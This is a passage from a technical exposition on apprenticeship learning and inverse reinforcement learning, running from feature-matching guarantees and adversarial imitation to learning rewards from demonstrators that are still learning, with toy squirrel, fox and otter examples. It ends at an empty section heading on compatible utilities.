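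The learner carries out a blend by drawing one of the policies at random at the start and following it throughout. With enough rounds, the squirrel's blend approaches an exact match, with 13 days in 24 at the oaks, 7 at the hedge and 4 in the nest. A designer who wants a single policy can choose one from the list. For any true weights, at least one policy on the final list comes within $\varepsilon$ of the demonstrator or beats it. Which one does so depends on the weights, which are unknown, so the designer has to judge the policies by looking at how they behave.

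### Rounds, demonstrations and two experiments

The blend gets closer in every round because the planner could always have returned the demonstrator's own policy. Whatever it does return must score at least as well under the current weights, and so lies at least as far in the direction in which the blend falls short. Abbeel and Ng prove that, until the distance drops below $\varepsilon$, each round multiplies it by at most $\sqrt{k}/\sqrt{k + (1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}$. It starts at no more than $\sqrt{k}/(1-\gamma)$, so the number of rounds is at most of order

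$$\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)\,\varepsilon}.$$

The learner must also estimate the demonstrator's totals from a finite number of trajectories. To come within $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$, it is enough to have

$$m \ \ge\ \frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\,\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

of them. Take ten features, $\gamma = 0.9$, a 5% chance of failure and an $\varepsilon$ of 1, which is a tenth of the most that any policy could earn. The formula then asks for about 12,000 trajectories. That is a lot, but the number of states doesn't appear in the formula, so a huge environment needs no more demonstrations than a small one with the same features.

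These results assume a perfect planner. Ambainis and Lim (2025), in *Quantum Algorithm for Apprenticeship Learning*, reworked the analysis for an imperfect one. Their bound on the number of rounds needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the demonstrator holds only if the planner's error is smaller than $\varepsilon^2$, so coming within 0.1 requires plans within 0.01 of the best. Their quantum version quadratically improves how the work per round scales with the numbers of features and actions, but that work also grows with at least the 24th power of $1/\varepsilon$.

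In Abbeel and Ng's first experiment, an optimal demonstrator moved around a grid of 128 by 128 cells, where 30% of its moves failed and sent it in a random direction. The researchers divided the grid into 64 square regions, with one feature for each, and gave about a tenth of the regions a positive reward. The algorithm approached the demonstrator's performance after only a few trajectories. A learner that copied the demonstrator's action wherever it had seen one, and otherwise moved at random, needed far more. Two others, which chose actions by region instead of by cell, never matched the demonstrator because no policy of that kind could. The algorithm benefited from the reward having a much simpler structure than the behaviour. It learned from even fewer trajectories when the researchers told it which regions had rewards.

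The second experiment used a driving simulator. One of the researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including a "nice" style that avoided collisions and a "nasty" one that hit as many cars as possible. The 15 features recorded the car's lane and its distance from the nearest car in that lane. After 30 rounds, the researchers looked through the policies and picked one for each style. The nice learner spent 60.4% of its time in the right lane, compared with 59.8% for the demonstrator, and almost never crashed. The nasty learner was in contact with another car 13% of the time, compared with 12% for the demonstrator. Its weights fit the style, with a large positive reward for collisions, although the theory doesn't guarantee anything about the weights. The experiment had no true reward to measure against, so success was judged by whether the learned driving had similar feature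 totals and looked right to the researchers, who had also provided the demonstrations.

### A guaranteed lead

The blend that matches the squirrel spends one day in six in the nest, where it gathers nothing. The squirrel wastes some of its time, so a learner that matches its totals must waste some too. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, made this their main objection to Abbeel and Ng's guarantee, which keeps the learner from doing much better than the demonstrator as well as much worse.

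Their remedy is to assume a little more about the reward. They require every weight to be zero or positive and the weights to sum to 1, so the designer must know in advance that more of each feature is never bad. The learner then looks for the mixed policy $\psi$ with the largest lead over the demonstrator under the least favourable weights:

$$v^* = \max_{\psi}\ \min_{w}\ \big[\,w \cdot \mu(\psi) - w \cdot \mu_E\,\big].$$

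This is a zero-sum game between a learner that picks the policy and an opponent that picks the weights. Von Neumann's minimax theorem allows us to swap the order without changing the value:

$$v^* = \min_{w}\ \max_{\psi}\ \big[\,w \cdot \mu(\psi) - w \cdot \mu_E\,\big].$$

With the weights chosen first, the inner maximum is the demonstrator's regret, which is the amount by which the best policy for those weights beats the demonstrator. So $v^*$ is the smallest regret the demonstrator could have under any allowed weights. Regret is never negative, so the learner can always at least match the demonstrator. The learner is guaranteed to do better only if no allowed weights make the demonstrator optimal, because otherwise the smallest regret is zero.

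The squirrel is in that position. Let $w$ be its weight on acorns and $1 - w$ its weight on berries. Working the oaks beats the squirrel by $0.6w - 0.2$, and working the hedge beats it by $0.6 - w$. Both margins are 0.1 at $w = 0.5$, and at any other weight one of them is larger than 0.1. So some policy beats the squirrel by at least 0.1, whatever weights the squirrel uses.

A single mixed policy can secure this lead without anyone knowing $w$. If the learner works the oaks with probability 0.625 and the hedge otherwise, it collects

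$$0.625 \times (1.0,\ 0.2) + 0.375 \times (0.2,\ 1.0) = (0.7,\ 0.5).$$

The learner gets 0.1 more of each than the squirrel does, so its reward is 0.1 higher under any allowed weights. It still doesn't know whether the squirrel prefers acorns. If only acorns count, the learner gets 0.7, but it could have gotten 1.0 by going to the oaks every day.

The guaranteed lead depends on the assumption about signs. Suppose berries rot and spoil the squirrel's store, so that each basket of them is worth −1 and acorns are worth nothing. The squirrel then scores −0.4 and the learner −0.5. A learner that had matched the squirrel's totals would also have scored −0.4. Syed and Schapire advise a designer who is unsure of a feature's sign to include both the feature and its negative. But the opponent can then weight the two equally, which cancels them and leaves a reward of zero. Every policy is optimal for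 a zero reward, so doing this with even one feature removes the guaranteed lead. A designer who can't supply the signs needs other evidence of what counts as better, such as people's rankings of demonstrations.

Syed and Schapire's MWAL algorithm starts with equal weights. In each round it plans for the current weights, then shifts weight towards the features on which the new policy trails the demonstrator. After $T$ rounds it returns an equal mixture of all the policies it found. With enough rounds and demonstrations, the mixture's value is at least the demonstrator's plus $v^* - \varepsilon$. The number of rounds grows with $\log k$, compared with $k \log k$ for Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. MWAL can also run without a demonstrator, in which case it maximises the worst-case value itself. In the acorn and berry example, it would then split its days equally and collect $(0.6, 0.6)$, which only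 ties with the squirrel on acorns. With the squirrel's demonstrations, it would spend more of its days at the oaks.

They compared MWAL with the projection algorithm in a driving simulator with features for speed, staying on the road and avoiding collisions.

| Demonstrator | Measure | Demonstrator's driving | Projection algorithm | MWAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, indifferent to collisions | Speed | Fast | Fast | Fast |
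| | Collisions per second | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Slow, tries to crash and leave the road | Speed | Slow | Slow | Medium |
| | Collisions per second | 2.23 | 2.23 | 0 |
| | Times off the road per second | 8.0 | 8.0 | 0 |
| None | Speed | – | – | Medium |
| | Collisions per second | – | – | 0 |

MWAL drove better than both demonstrators by the designers' standards. With the slow driver, however, its results were the same as with no demonstrator at all, so its improvement over that driver came entirely from the signs the designers had assigned to the features. The slow driver was trying to crash. If that was its real aim, its reward lay outside the allowed set, and the projection algorithm served it far better than MWAL did. MWAL corrected the driver's mistakes if the designers were right about the signs; otherwise, it overrode the driver's wishes.

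### From a list of features to a classifier

Abbeel and Ng's method and Syed and Schapire's method solve the same kind of problem with different sets of rewards. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, write it in terms of costs, which are negative rewards:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{c \in \mathcal{C}}\ \big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[c(s,a)]\big).$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ stands for the expected discounted total, $\pi_E$ is the demonstrator's policy, and $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of costs the opponent may choose from. If $\mathcal{C}$ contains all weighted sums of the features with weights of length at most 1, the maximum is the distance between the two sets of feature expectations.

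A larger $\mathcal{C}$ protects the learner against more possible rewards. If it contains every function of the state and action, the learner must match the discounted frequency with which the demonstrator takes each action in each state, which Ho and Ermon call the occupancy measure. Only one policy has any given occupancy measure, so a perfect match means copying the demonstrator's policy exactly, and apprenticeship learning becomes imitation. An exact match is also a bad target when the record is finite. In a large environment, the record omits most states and actions that the demonstrator might visit, and matching it exactly would prevent the learner from visiting them.

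Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) relaxes the requirement that the learner match the demonstrator exactly. It trains a neural network to distinguish the learner's states and actions from the demonstrator's. The learner then improves its policy using a reward for behaviour that the network classifies as the demonstrator's, and the two steps repeat. Methods of this kind are called adversarial imitation learning. When the learner matches the demonstrator perfectly, the network can do no better than assign a probability of one half to every state and action. The learner's reward is then the same everywhere, so it gives no information about what the demonstrator wants.

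Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole to making a humanoid run. On the harder tasks, it almost always reached at least 70% of the demonstrator's performance. Linear-feature versions of the two older methods did worse than random actions on a task with a four-legged "ant". Behavioural cloning trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's action in each state. It never got beyond 60% on the humanoid, where GAIL matched the demonstrator with every amount of data they tried. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on one task, reaching for a target with a robot arm. GAIL needed about as much practice in the simulator as training the demonstrators from the true reward had taken.

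*Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) puts these methods and behavioural cloning into one framework. It defines a moment as the average of some function over a policy's behaviour, so feature expectations are one example. The opponent chooses functions from a class that contains the negative of each of its members. As with Syed and Schapire's doubled features, this makes the value of the game zero, so the learner can hope to match the demonstrator but is not guaranteed to do better.

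The framework also explains why cloning can fail badly. Suppose a task has $T$ steps, and the learner makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step in the demonstrator's states. If one mistake sends it over a cliff, it may lose all reward for the rest of the task. The chance of a fall is roughly $\varepsilon T$ and the loss from a fall is up to $T$, so the expected loss can reach the order of $\varepsilon T^2$. A learner that practises in the environment and compares whole trajectories detects the time it spends at the bottom of the cliff, because the demonstrator spends none there. If its average mismatch per step is $\varepsilon$, its loss is only of order $\varepsilon T$. With $T = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, and ignoring constant factors, the loss is 0.1 instead of 10.

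Choosing among the policies that match the demonstrator is separate from choosing how many functions the opponent may use. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) points out that many policies can have the same feature expectations. If the features cover the reward, these policies are equally good, so the choice doesn't affect performance, but it does matter for predicting the demonstrator. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) uses the principle of maximum entropy to choose a single distribution over sequences of decisions, with the same performance guarantees.

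### Avoiding a full search in every round

All these methods can require many interactions with the environment, because in each round the learner may have to solve a whole reinforcement learning problem for a reward that it will soon discard. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, prove that in the worst case this takes a number of interactions of order $|\mathcal{A}|^T$, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions and $T$ is the number of steps. For example, a maze that forks in two at each of 30 steps, with a prize at the end of only one path, has about a billion paths to try.

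The learner, however, has a record of someone who found the prize. Swamy and colleagues use it by starting the learner's practice from states that the demonstrator visited. One of their algorithms works backward from the last step. It places the learner in states that the demonstrator reached just before the end and finds a good final action. Then it moves back one step at a time, finding a good action at each step given what the learner will do next. The number of interactions per step grows polynomially, with $T^3|\mathcal{A}|^2$, instead of exponentially.

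The learner doesn't need to find the best policy for each of the opponent's rewards. If it does as well as the demonstrator on average over the rounds, while the opponent keeps choosing rewards on which the learner trails, it ends up doing about as well as the demonstrator under every reward in the class. Practising near the demonstrator's states is enough to achieve this.

The drawback is that the worst-case loss goes back up to the order of $\varepsilon T^2$, because a learner that only practises in the demonstrator's states may not learn how to reach them. Cloning has a worst-case loss of the same order, but the learner, unlike a clone, can allow for its own later mistakes. Suppose the demonstrator walks along the middle of three rows, the bottom row is bad, and the learner sometimes slips down a row on its second step. A clone goes straight ahead on its first step, whereas a learner that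 has practised the rest of the walk steps up a row first, so that the slip does no harm.

Swamy and colleagues' practical version, FILTER, starts the learner sometimes in the demonstrator's states and sometimes in ordinary starting states. They tested it on simulated walking robots and on mazes, with 25 demonstrations each. It found good policies faster than an improved version of GAIL in four of the five environments. An even mix of the two kinds of start worked best for walking, while always starting from the demonstrator's states worked better in the mazes, where finding the way is the hard part. The method needs a simulator that can place the learner in any chosen state, which isn't possible with a real car in traffic.

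Other methods reduce the learner's work without such resets. In *Online Apprenticeship Learning*, Shani, Zahavy and Mannor (2021) have the learner make one small improvement to its policy each round instead of solving the problem completely. They prove that its average shortfall still shrinks as it practises, down to an error that depends on the number of demonstrations. In *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Swamy and colleagues (2024) instead keep the learner close to the demonstrator's data while it plans.

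Starting from the demonstrator's states helps less if the learner can't do what the demonstrator does. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, give the example of a humanoid robot that can finish a backflip from the halfway point but can't reach it. They prove that it is then better to practise from a wider range of states, including those that good policies within the robot's abilities would reach. Recordings of less skilful robots can supply such states.

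Theorists are also still reducing the data required. The general guarantees for adversarial imitation require on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ demonstrations and practice runs. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, reduce both to order $1/\varepsilon$ by penalising large rewards and departures from a reference policy. Their $\varepsilon$ measures the error in this modified game rather than the plain gap between learner and demonstrator. They also note that behavioural cloning already achieves order $1/\varepsilon$ on the plain gap, without practice runs, if the demonstrator always takes the same action in the same state.

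### What the features leave out

None of these guarantees covers things the demonstrator cares about but the features don't measure. Suppose a hawk watches the hedge, and the squirrel gathers fewer berries than it could because it waits for the hawk to leave. To a learner that counts only acorns and berries, the waiting is wasted time. The policy with the guaranteed lead of 0.1 sends the learner to the hedge three days in eight, whether or not the hawk is there. The blend that exactly matches the squirrel's totals isn't safe either, since it goes to the hedge 7 days in 24 and also doesn't wait for the hawk to leave.

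Leaving a small part of the reward out of the features does limited damage. If the features miss at most $e$ of the reward in any state, the error in any policy's value is at most $e/(1-\gamma)$, so the gap between learner and demonstrator grows by at most twice that. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $e = 0.01$, the gap grows by at most 2, in a task where the most anyone can earn is about 100. The bound is much larger when the features omit something with a large effect on the reward, such as a hawk.

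A designer who is unsure what the reward depends on can add more features, but the learner must then match the demonstrator's total for each one, and Abbeel and Ng's bounds on rounds and demonstrations grow with the number of features. Extra features also give the opponent in Syed and Schapire's game more weights to choose from, so the learner's guaranteed lead over the demonstrator stays the same or shrinks.

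Neu and Szepesvári, in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (2012), argue that Abbeel and Ng's guarantee also requires the designer to have scaled the features correctly. If a basket of acorns is worth 50 rather than at most 1, a learner that collects 0.02 fewer baskets than the squirrel loses a whole unit of reward.

Finally, the learner's policy is suited to a single environment. Suppose the acorn crop fails, and a day at the oaks now yields $(0.3, 0.2)$. The policy that used to beat the squirrel now brings in only $(0.26, 0.5)$. No policy can now reach the squirrel's old total of 0.6 baskets of acorns, so that total can't serve as a target either. Whether to give up on the oaks depends on how much an acorn is worth in berries, which the learner never had to find out before. Swamy and colleagues do cite examples in robotics and computer vision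 where a single reward, learned across many instances of a task, guided behaviour in new ones. But the guarantee for matching totals applies only where the learner can compare its own totals with the demonstrator's, and after the crop fails, that requires observing a squirrel again.

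## Which standards of success can be met when the reward cannot be pinned down?

A learner that matches the squirrel's totals does as well as the squirrel without finding out what an acorn is worth. Other standards lie between acting well and stating the reward, and which ones a learner can meet depends on how the demonstrator behaves. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) compares three standards for a demonstrator that is itself still learning. In one of its examples, a service recommends films to someone who is trying out genres and hasn't yet discovered that they like thrillers best.

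### Three ways to score a guess

Suppose a fox has just moved to the edge of a town. Each night it visits the bins, the orchard or the pond, which give it rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. It can discover these rewards only by visiting. The learner sees where the fox goes but not the reward it gets. Before each night $t$, the learner guesses that the true reward $R^*$ is $R_t$, and we add up the errors in these guesses over $T$ nights.

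Best-response distance measures what the learner would lose by acting on its guesses. If $a^*$ is the best place and $a_t$ is the place that looks best under $R_t$, the total loss is

$$D_{\text{BR}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(R^*(a^*) - R^*(a_t)\big).$$

The next measure compares behaviour. It turns the guess and the true reward into softmax policies with the same $\beta$, and adds up the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them, which is zero only when the two policies have the same probabilities:

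$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{KL}\big(\pi_{R_t} \,\|\, \pi_{R^*}\big).$$

The last compares the rewards themselves, by the largest error in any of the numbers:

$$D_{\infty} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \max_a |R_t(a) - R^*(a)|.$$

With $\beta = 2$, three possible guesses about the fox would score as follows on a single night.

| Guess for bins, orchard, pond | Best-response loss | KL divergence | Distance between rewards |
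|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.5 |
| 2, 1.5, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.4, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.6 |

The guess of 1, 0, 0 is good enough for choosing where to go, but it wouldn't help in choosing between the orchard and the pond if the town locked up its bins. The guess of 2, 1.5, 1 adds the same amount to every reward, which no choice between places could reveal. When they estimate rewards, Abdel Sadek and colleagues deal with this by assuming that the learner knows their sum.

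A small distance between rewards guarantees a good score on the other two measures. If every estimated reward is within $e$ of the truth, the learner can overrate its own choice by at most $e$ and underrate the best place by at most $e$, so it loses at most $2e$. The KL divergence is at most $2\beta e$. The converse doesn't hold, since a learner can go to the right place every night and still be badly wrong about the orchard's reward.

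### Copying a demonstrator that improves

How much can we learn if we assume only that the fox gets better? Suppose its total regret over $T$ nights is at most $f(T)$, where $f$ grows more slowly than $T$. Its average regret per night then shrinks towards zero. Theorists call such an agent "no-regret".

The learner can do well on best-response distance by guessing that wherever the fox went last night is worth 1 and everywhere else is worth 0. Acting on this guess means going where the fox went the night before. The learner therefore suffers the fox's losses one night late, plus at most 1 for the first night, when it has nothing to copy:

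$$D_{\text{BR}} \le 1 + f(T).$$

If $f(T) = \sqrt{T}$, the learner loses at most 31 over 900 nights. If it must choose one place at the end, it can choose the one the fox visited most. The fox must have gone there at least 300 times, and the fox's total regret is at most 30, so this place is within 0.1 of the best.

With many states, the learner copies whatever the demonstrator last did in the current state. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give a bound of $|S| + f(T)$, where $|S|$ is the number of states, and say that the same proof works, with one blind guess for each state. But the proof assumes that a wrong guess loses at most one step's reward. Suppose the first move is a choice between a garden full of food and a pit with no way out. A fox that knows the area has no regret, but a learner that has to guess before watching the fox may lose all $T$ steps' reward. The bound holds if actions don't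 affect which states come up.

Copying reveals nothing about how good the other places are, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no algorithm can reliably do better at learning this. A fox that goes to the bins every night from the start has no regret if the bins are worth 1 and the other two places nothing, or if all three are worth one third. The learner sees the same record in both cases, and knowing that the values add up to 1 doesn't help. The two possible values for the bins differ by two thirds, so any guess at their value is off by at least one third in one of the cases. Over $T$ nights, the total error must reach at least $T/3$ for one of the two rewards.

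The same example rules out a guarantee on KL divergence. With $\beta = 2$, a softmax fox would visit the bins on 79% of nights under one reward and 33% under the other, so no guess can be close to both policies. In both cases the error can grow in proportion to $T$, whatever the algorithm, because a no-regret demonstrator need not try inferior options. It may pick the best one from the start, by luck or because it already knows which is best.

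### What inferior choices reveal

As with the lizard, a softmax demonstrator chooses an option less often the worse it is. With $\beta = 2$, once our fox knows what each place is worth, it goes to the bins on 67% of nights, the orchard on 24% and the pond on 9%.

The learner can therefore work backwards from the number of visits $N$:

$$R(a) - R(b) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{N(a)}{N(b)}.$$

If the fox visited the bins 133 times, the orchard 49 times and the pond 18 times, this correctly puts the bins 0.50 above the orchard and 1.00 above the pond.

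A fox that is still learning complicates this, because some of those visits reflect its mistaken beliefs. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the fox chooses by softmax on its current estimates, and that the total error in these estimates grows more slowly than $T$. Visits based on mistaken beliefs then matter less and less. If the fox's total error grows like $\sqrt{T}$, the learner's total error in the reward grows at most like $\sqrt{T\log(|A|T/\varepsilon)}$ with probability $1 - \varepsilon$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions. The learner's average error per night therefore goes to zero, which was impossible to guarantee for a no-regret demonstrator.

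The result requires the learner to know $\beta$, and it counts errors only after the fox has tried every action at least once. The bound also gets worse as the rarest action gets rarer. With $\beta = 10$, the fox would visit the pond about once in 22,000 nights, so the learner would take a long time to find out how bad the pond is. A very small $\beta$ is no better, because the fox then visits all three places about equally often whatever they are worth. The learner therefore gets the most information from a demonstrator that favors good actions but still takes bad ones fairly often.

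Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that some algorithm can keep the total KL divergence to order $\beta\sqrt{|A|T}$ with a single state, and to order $\beta\sqrt{T}$ times a polynomial in the numbers of states and actions with many states. They also list the corresponding questions about best-response loss as open. With a single state, their theorem about rewards already gives a weaker guarantee on both measures, since the best-response loss is at most twice the error in the reward and the KL divergence is at most $2\beta$ times that error. The open question in that case is whether the learner can avoid the wait for every action and the penalty for rare ones.

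A bound on divergence would also limit best-response loss, though less tightly than the paper states. The paper says that a divergence of at most $f(T)$ implies a loss of order $f(T)$, but its proof supports only a bound of order $\sqrt{T f(T)}$, which still grows more slowly than $T$.

With many states, the theorem covers action values instead of rewards. The learner recovers how much better one action is than another in each state, with less weight on states the demonstrator seldom visits. Even with this guarantee, which looks the strongest, the learner still couldn't tell whether the lizard likes basking or only arriving.

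Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build this limit into their measure of success. They consider a demonstrator with a fixed policy and a reward that is a weighted sum of features. Their measure counts an error in the weights only to the extent that it would change behaviour, so an error that amounts to shaping is not counted. With $n$ demonstrations, the squared error on this measure and the excess divergence between the demonstrator's trajectories and the learner's both fall in proportion to $1/n$. Earlier guarantees for this kind of IRL improved only as $1/\sqrt{n}$.

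### Watching how the demonstrator learns

The fox that always went to the bins shows that "no-regret" is too weak an assumption for learning the reward, though some no-regret demonstrators may still be informative. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the learner also knows the demonstrator's learning algorithm.

If the fox's takings vary from night to night, it has to visit each place many times. One standard algorithm the fox might follow tries all the options in turn and drops one when its average falls more than about $2\sqrt{2\log T/n}$ behind the best, where $n$ is the number of visits to each place so far and $T$ is the total number of visits in the run. The learner can't see the averages, but it can see when the fox stops going to the orchard, and the gap must then be close to the threshold. In a run of 10,000 visits, a fox that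 gives up on the orchard after 295 tries has found it about 0.5 worse than the bins. If it gives up after 91 tries, the gap is about 0.9.

Guo and colleagues prove that the error in such an estimate is of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, up to a logarithmic factor, where $n$ is the expected number of times the demonstrator tries the inferior option. No method can improve on $1/\sqrt{n}$ in general. This is nearly as good as observing the rewards directly and averaging them. A demonstrator that tries bad options more often therefore reveals more about them. With two options, the error shrinks as one over the square root of the demonstrator's regret.

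This has a proposed use in battery research, where the record of an experiment may show which charging methods an algorithm chose to test. In simulations based on real battery data, with 20 charging methods, estimates of battery lifetime improved as the record got longer. An engineer could in principle use such a record to estimate how well the rejected methods work without testing them again.

How much a demonstrator's choices reveal about the reward depends on the algorithm it uses to learn. A demonstrator could try options at random for about $T^{2/3}$ rounds, then commit to whichever did best. Its regret would grow more slowly than $T$, but its choices would show only which option did best. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) extends the idea of inferring the reward from a demonstrator that is still learning to tasks with many states. The observer sees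 trajectories from each of the demonstrator's successive policies and looks for the reward that explains the changes between them.

Another standard is to recover what the demonstrator currently believes about the rewards, which may differ from the truth. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (Petriconi, Menet and Vernade, 2026) studies demonstrators that choose at random, with probabilities that depend on their reward estimates and how uncertain they are. If the learner knows those probabilities, the demonstrator's prior uncertainty and the amount of noise in the rewards, it can calculate how much better the demonstrator thinks one option is than another. The calculation is exact if the demonstrator exactly matches the paper's reference algorithm. In simulations with four options, demonstrators eventually settled on one, and their choices then revealed almost nothing about the size of the gaps,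 because a demonstrator that has stopped choosing an option behaves the same whether it thinks that option is slightly worse or much worse.

### Asking for the right demonstrations

So far the learner has had no control over which demonstrations it sees. If it can choose the situations in which it watches the demonstrator, the best choice depends on the standard it is trying to meet.

Suppose the fox takes one of two paths at a ditch and one of two paths at a fence. Under the learner's prior, left is better at the ditch by either 0.1 or 0.75, with equal odds. One path at the fence is better by 0.15, and it is equally likely to be left or right. With $\beta = 2$, the fox goes left either 55% or 82% of the time at the ditch, and either 57% or 43% of the time at the fence. Watching one choice yields an average of 0.06 bits of information about the reward at the ditch and 0.016 bits at the fence.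 But a learner that only needs to choose the better path should watch at the fence, because it will go left at the ditch whatever it sees there.

*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) gives a rule for choosing demonstrations for each of these two aims. The learner starts with a probability distribution over rewards and updates it after each demonstration, assuming that the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational with a known $\beta$. The first rule, Reward-EIG, picks the starting state with the highest expected information gain about the reward. The second, PAC-EIG, is meant to produce a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) policy, which means that the probability of its regret being $\epsilon$ or more, given what the learner has seen, is at most $\delta$.

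For each state $s$ and alternative action $a$, PAC-EIG considers how much better $a$ would be than the learner's planned action $\pi(s)$, if the learner acted optimally afterwards:

$$\max\{0,\ Q^*(s,a) - Q^*(s,\pi(s))\}.$$

It labels the planned action "correct" relative to $a$ if this is zero, "approximately correct" if it is below $(1-\gamma)\epsilon$, and "not correct" otherwise. A policy that loses less than $(1-\gamma)\epsilon$ at every step loses less than $\epsilon$ in total, because the discount weights sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$. The labels are unknown, so the learner requests the demonstration expected to give the most information about them.

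Looking at each decision separately avoids a mistake in an earlier method, ActiveVaR, which asks for a demonstration wherever the learner's policy might lose the most from that point on. For example, suppose a learner faces a choice between +2 and −2, then one between +10 and −10, without knowing which action is which. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the possible loss is largest from the first choice, because it includes the losses from both, so ActiveVaR asks about that one. This lowers the expected regret, averaged over the two starting points, from 10.5 to 9.5, whereas asking about the second choice would lower it to 1.

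Bajgar and colleagues prove that as long as no policy meets the PAC standard, some state offers at least a minimum amount of information about the labels. Since the initial uncertainty is finite, the expected number of requests is at most

$$\frac{4\log(3)\,|A|^3(|A|-1)^4|S|^2}{\delta\,\big(1-e^{-\beta(1-\gamma)\epsilon}\big)^2}.$$

For a grid of 100 cells with five actions, $\beta = 4$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = \delta = 0.1$, this comes to about nine trillion. The bound is useless for planning, but it shows that the learner can't get stuck on an uninformative question forever.

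An earlier method, which looks for states where the demonstrator's next action is hard to predict, got stuck in the experiments. One test grid contained a "jail" cell with no exit, where every action was equally good. The method chose the jail for every query and learned nothing useful. Both new rules found an optimal policy within ten demonstrations in all 16 versions of this grid.

In the other experiments, every cell had a random reward. On a 10-by-10 grid with only two possible starting cells, the best method was a version of PAC-EIG that gives more weight to cells the learner's policy visits often. By the 50th request, each for a single action, it had reached zero regret and met the PAC standard with $\epsilon = \delta = 0.1$. Plain PAC-EIG, Reward-EIG and ActiveVaR performed about equally well, but still had more regret at that stage. So the advantage came from ignoring parts of the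 grid that the learner would seldom visit. On an 8-by-8 grid where the learner could start anywhere, Reward-EIG, PAC-EIG and ActiveVaR were about equally good at learning the reward and reducing regret.

A policy certified for one grid may still fail in another. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) therefore has the learner choose the environment in which it observes the demonstrator. A robotics laboratory, for example, can change the weight of an object or the friction of a surface much more cheaply than it can pay a skilled operator for another demonstration. The learner first goes through each available environment to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then picks the environment that would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still most uncertain.

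The analysis assumes a softmax demonstrator with a known $\beta$ and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. After $n$ rounds, the learner's largest loss across the available environments is of order $1/n$, up to logarithmic factors, and this rate doesn't depend on the number of environments. In the experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn a reward that transferred equally well. In an environment outside the set, some error may remain however many demonstrations the learner sees, because good behaviour there can depend on a part of the reward that made no difference in the others.

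## When does an observed policy settle what a more capable agent should do?

A learner that can do more than its demonstrator is in much the same position as one that moves to a new environment. It has options the demonstrator never had, and the demonstrator's choices may or may not reveal which to take. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of AI alignment, described a way to think about this in an online discussion with Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher. Her construction assumes that the demonstrator is optimal and that the learner knows what else the demonstrator could have done. The unknown is a utility function over outcomes instead of a step-by-step reward.

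### A cone of utilities

Every policy leads to each possible outcome with some probability, so choosing a policy amounts to choosing a probability distribution over outcomes. Let $M$ be the set of distributions that the demonstrator can bring about, and $\mu$ the one it chose. Kosoy assumes that the demonstrator can also toss a coin between any two policies, which makes $M$ convex. The utilities that fit the choice are

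$$C_M(\mu) = \{\,u : \mathbb{E}_\mu[u] \ge \mathbb{E}_m[u] \ \text{ for every } m \in M\,\}.$$

This is the outcome version of the feasible set. It is a convex cone, because multiplying a compatible utility by a positive number gives another compatible utility, and so does adding two compatible utilities. The cone contains both the demonstrator's true utility and the utility that assigns zero to every outcome.

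Suppose an otter can bring home any combination of up to one kilo of fish and up to one kilo of crab a day, and always brings home a full kilo of each. Its utility is a weighted sum of the two amounts, with unknown weights $w_1$ for fish and $w_2$ for crab. Then $M$ is the unit square and $\mu$ is the corner $(1,1)$. If either weight were negative, the otter would do better to bring home none of that food. All other pairs of weights fit its behavior, so the cone is the quarter of the plane where $w_1, w_2 \ge 0$.

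Kosoy proposed that the learner take one utility $\hat u$ from the inside of the cone, such as "some kind of centroid", and optimise it over the larger set $N$ of distributions it can bring about itself. The inside matters because utilities on the edge have ties. With weights of 1 and 0, the otter's actual catch is no better than a kilo of fish and no crab, so a learner with this estimate might never bring home crab. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) similarly points out that a compatible reward can have optimal policies besides the demonstrator's, and these could be any policies, however badly they do on the true reward.

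A utility from the inside has no such ties, because if another option tied with $\mu$, the slightest change in that option's favour would make $\mu$ second best, and the utility would be on the edge. Near-ties are still possible. With weights of 0.001 each, a planner that stops within 0.01 of the best value could return a policy that brings home nothing. *Reward Compatibility* also warns about this, since planners in practice find only approximately optimal policies. So the learner needs to fix the scale of its estimate as well as its direction.

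### When every compatible utility agrees

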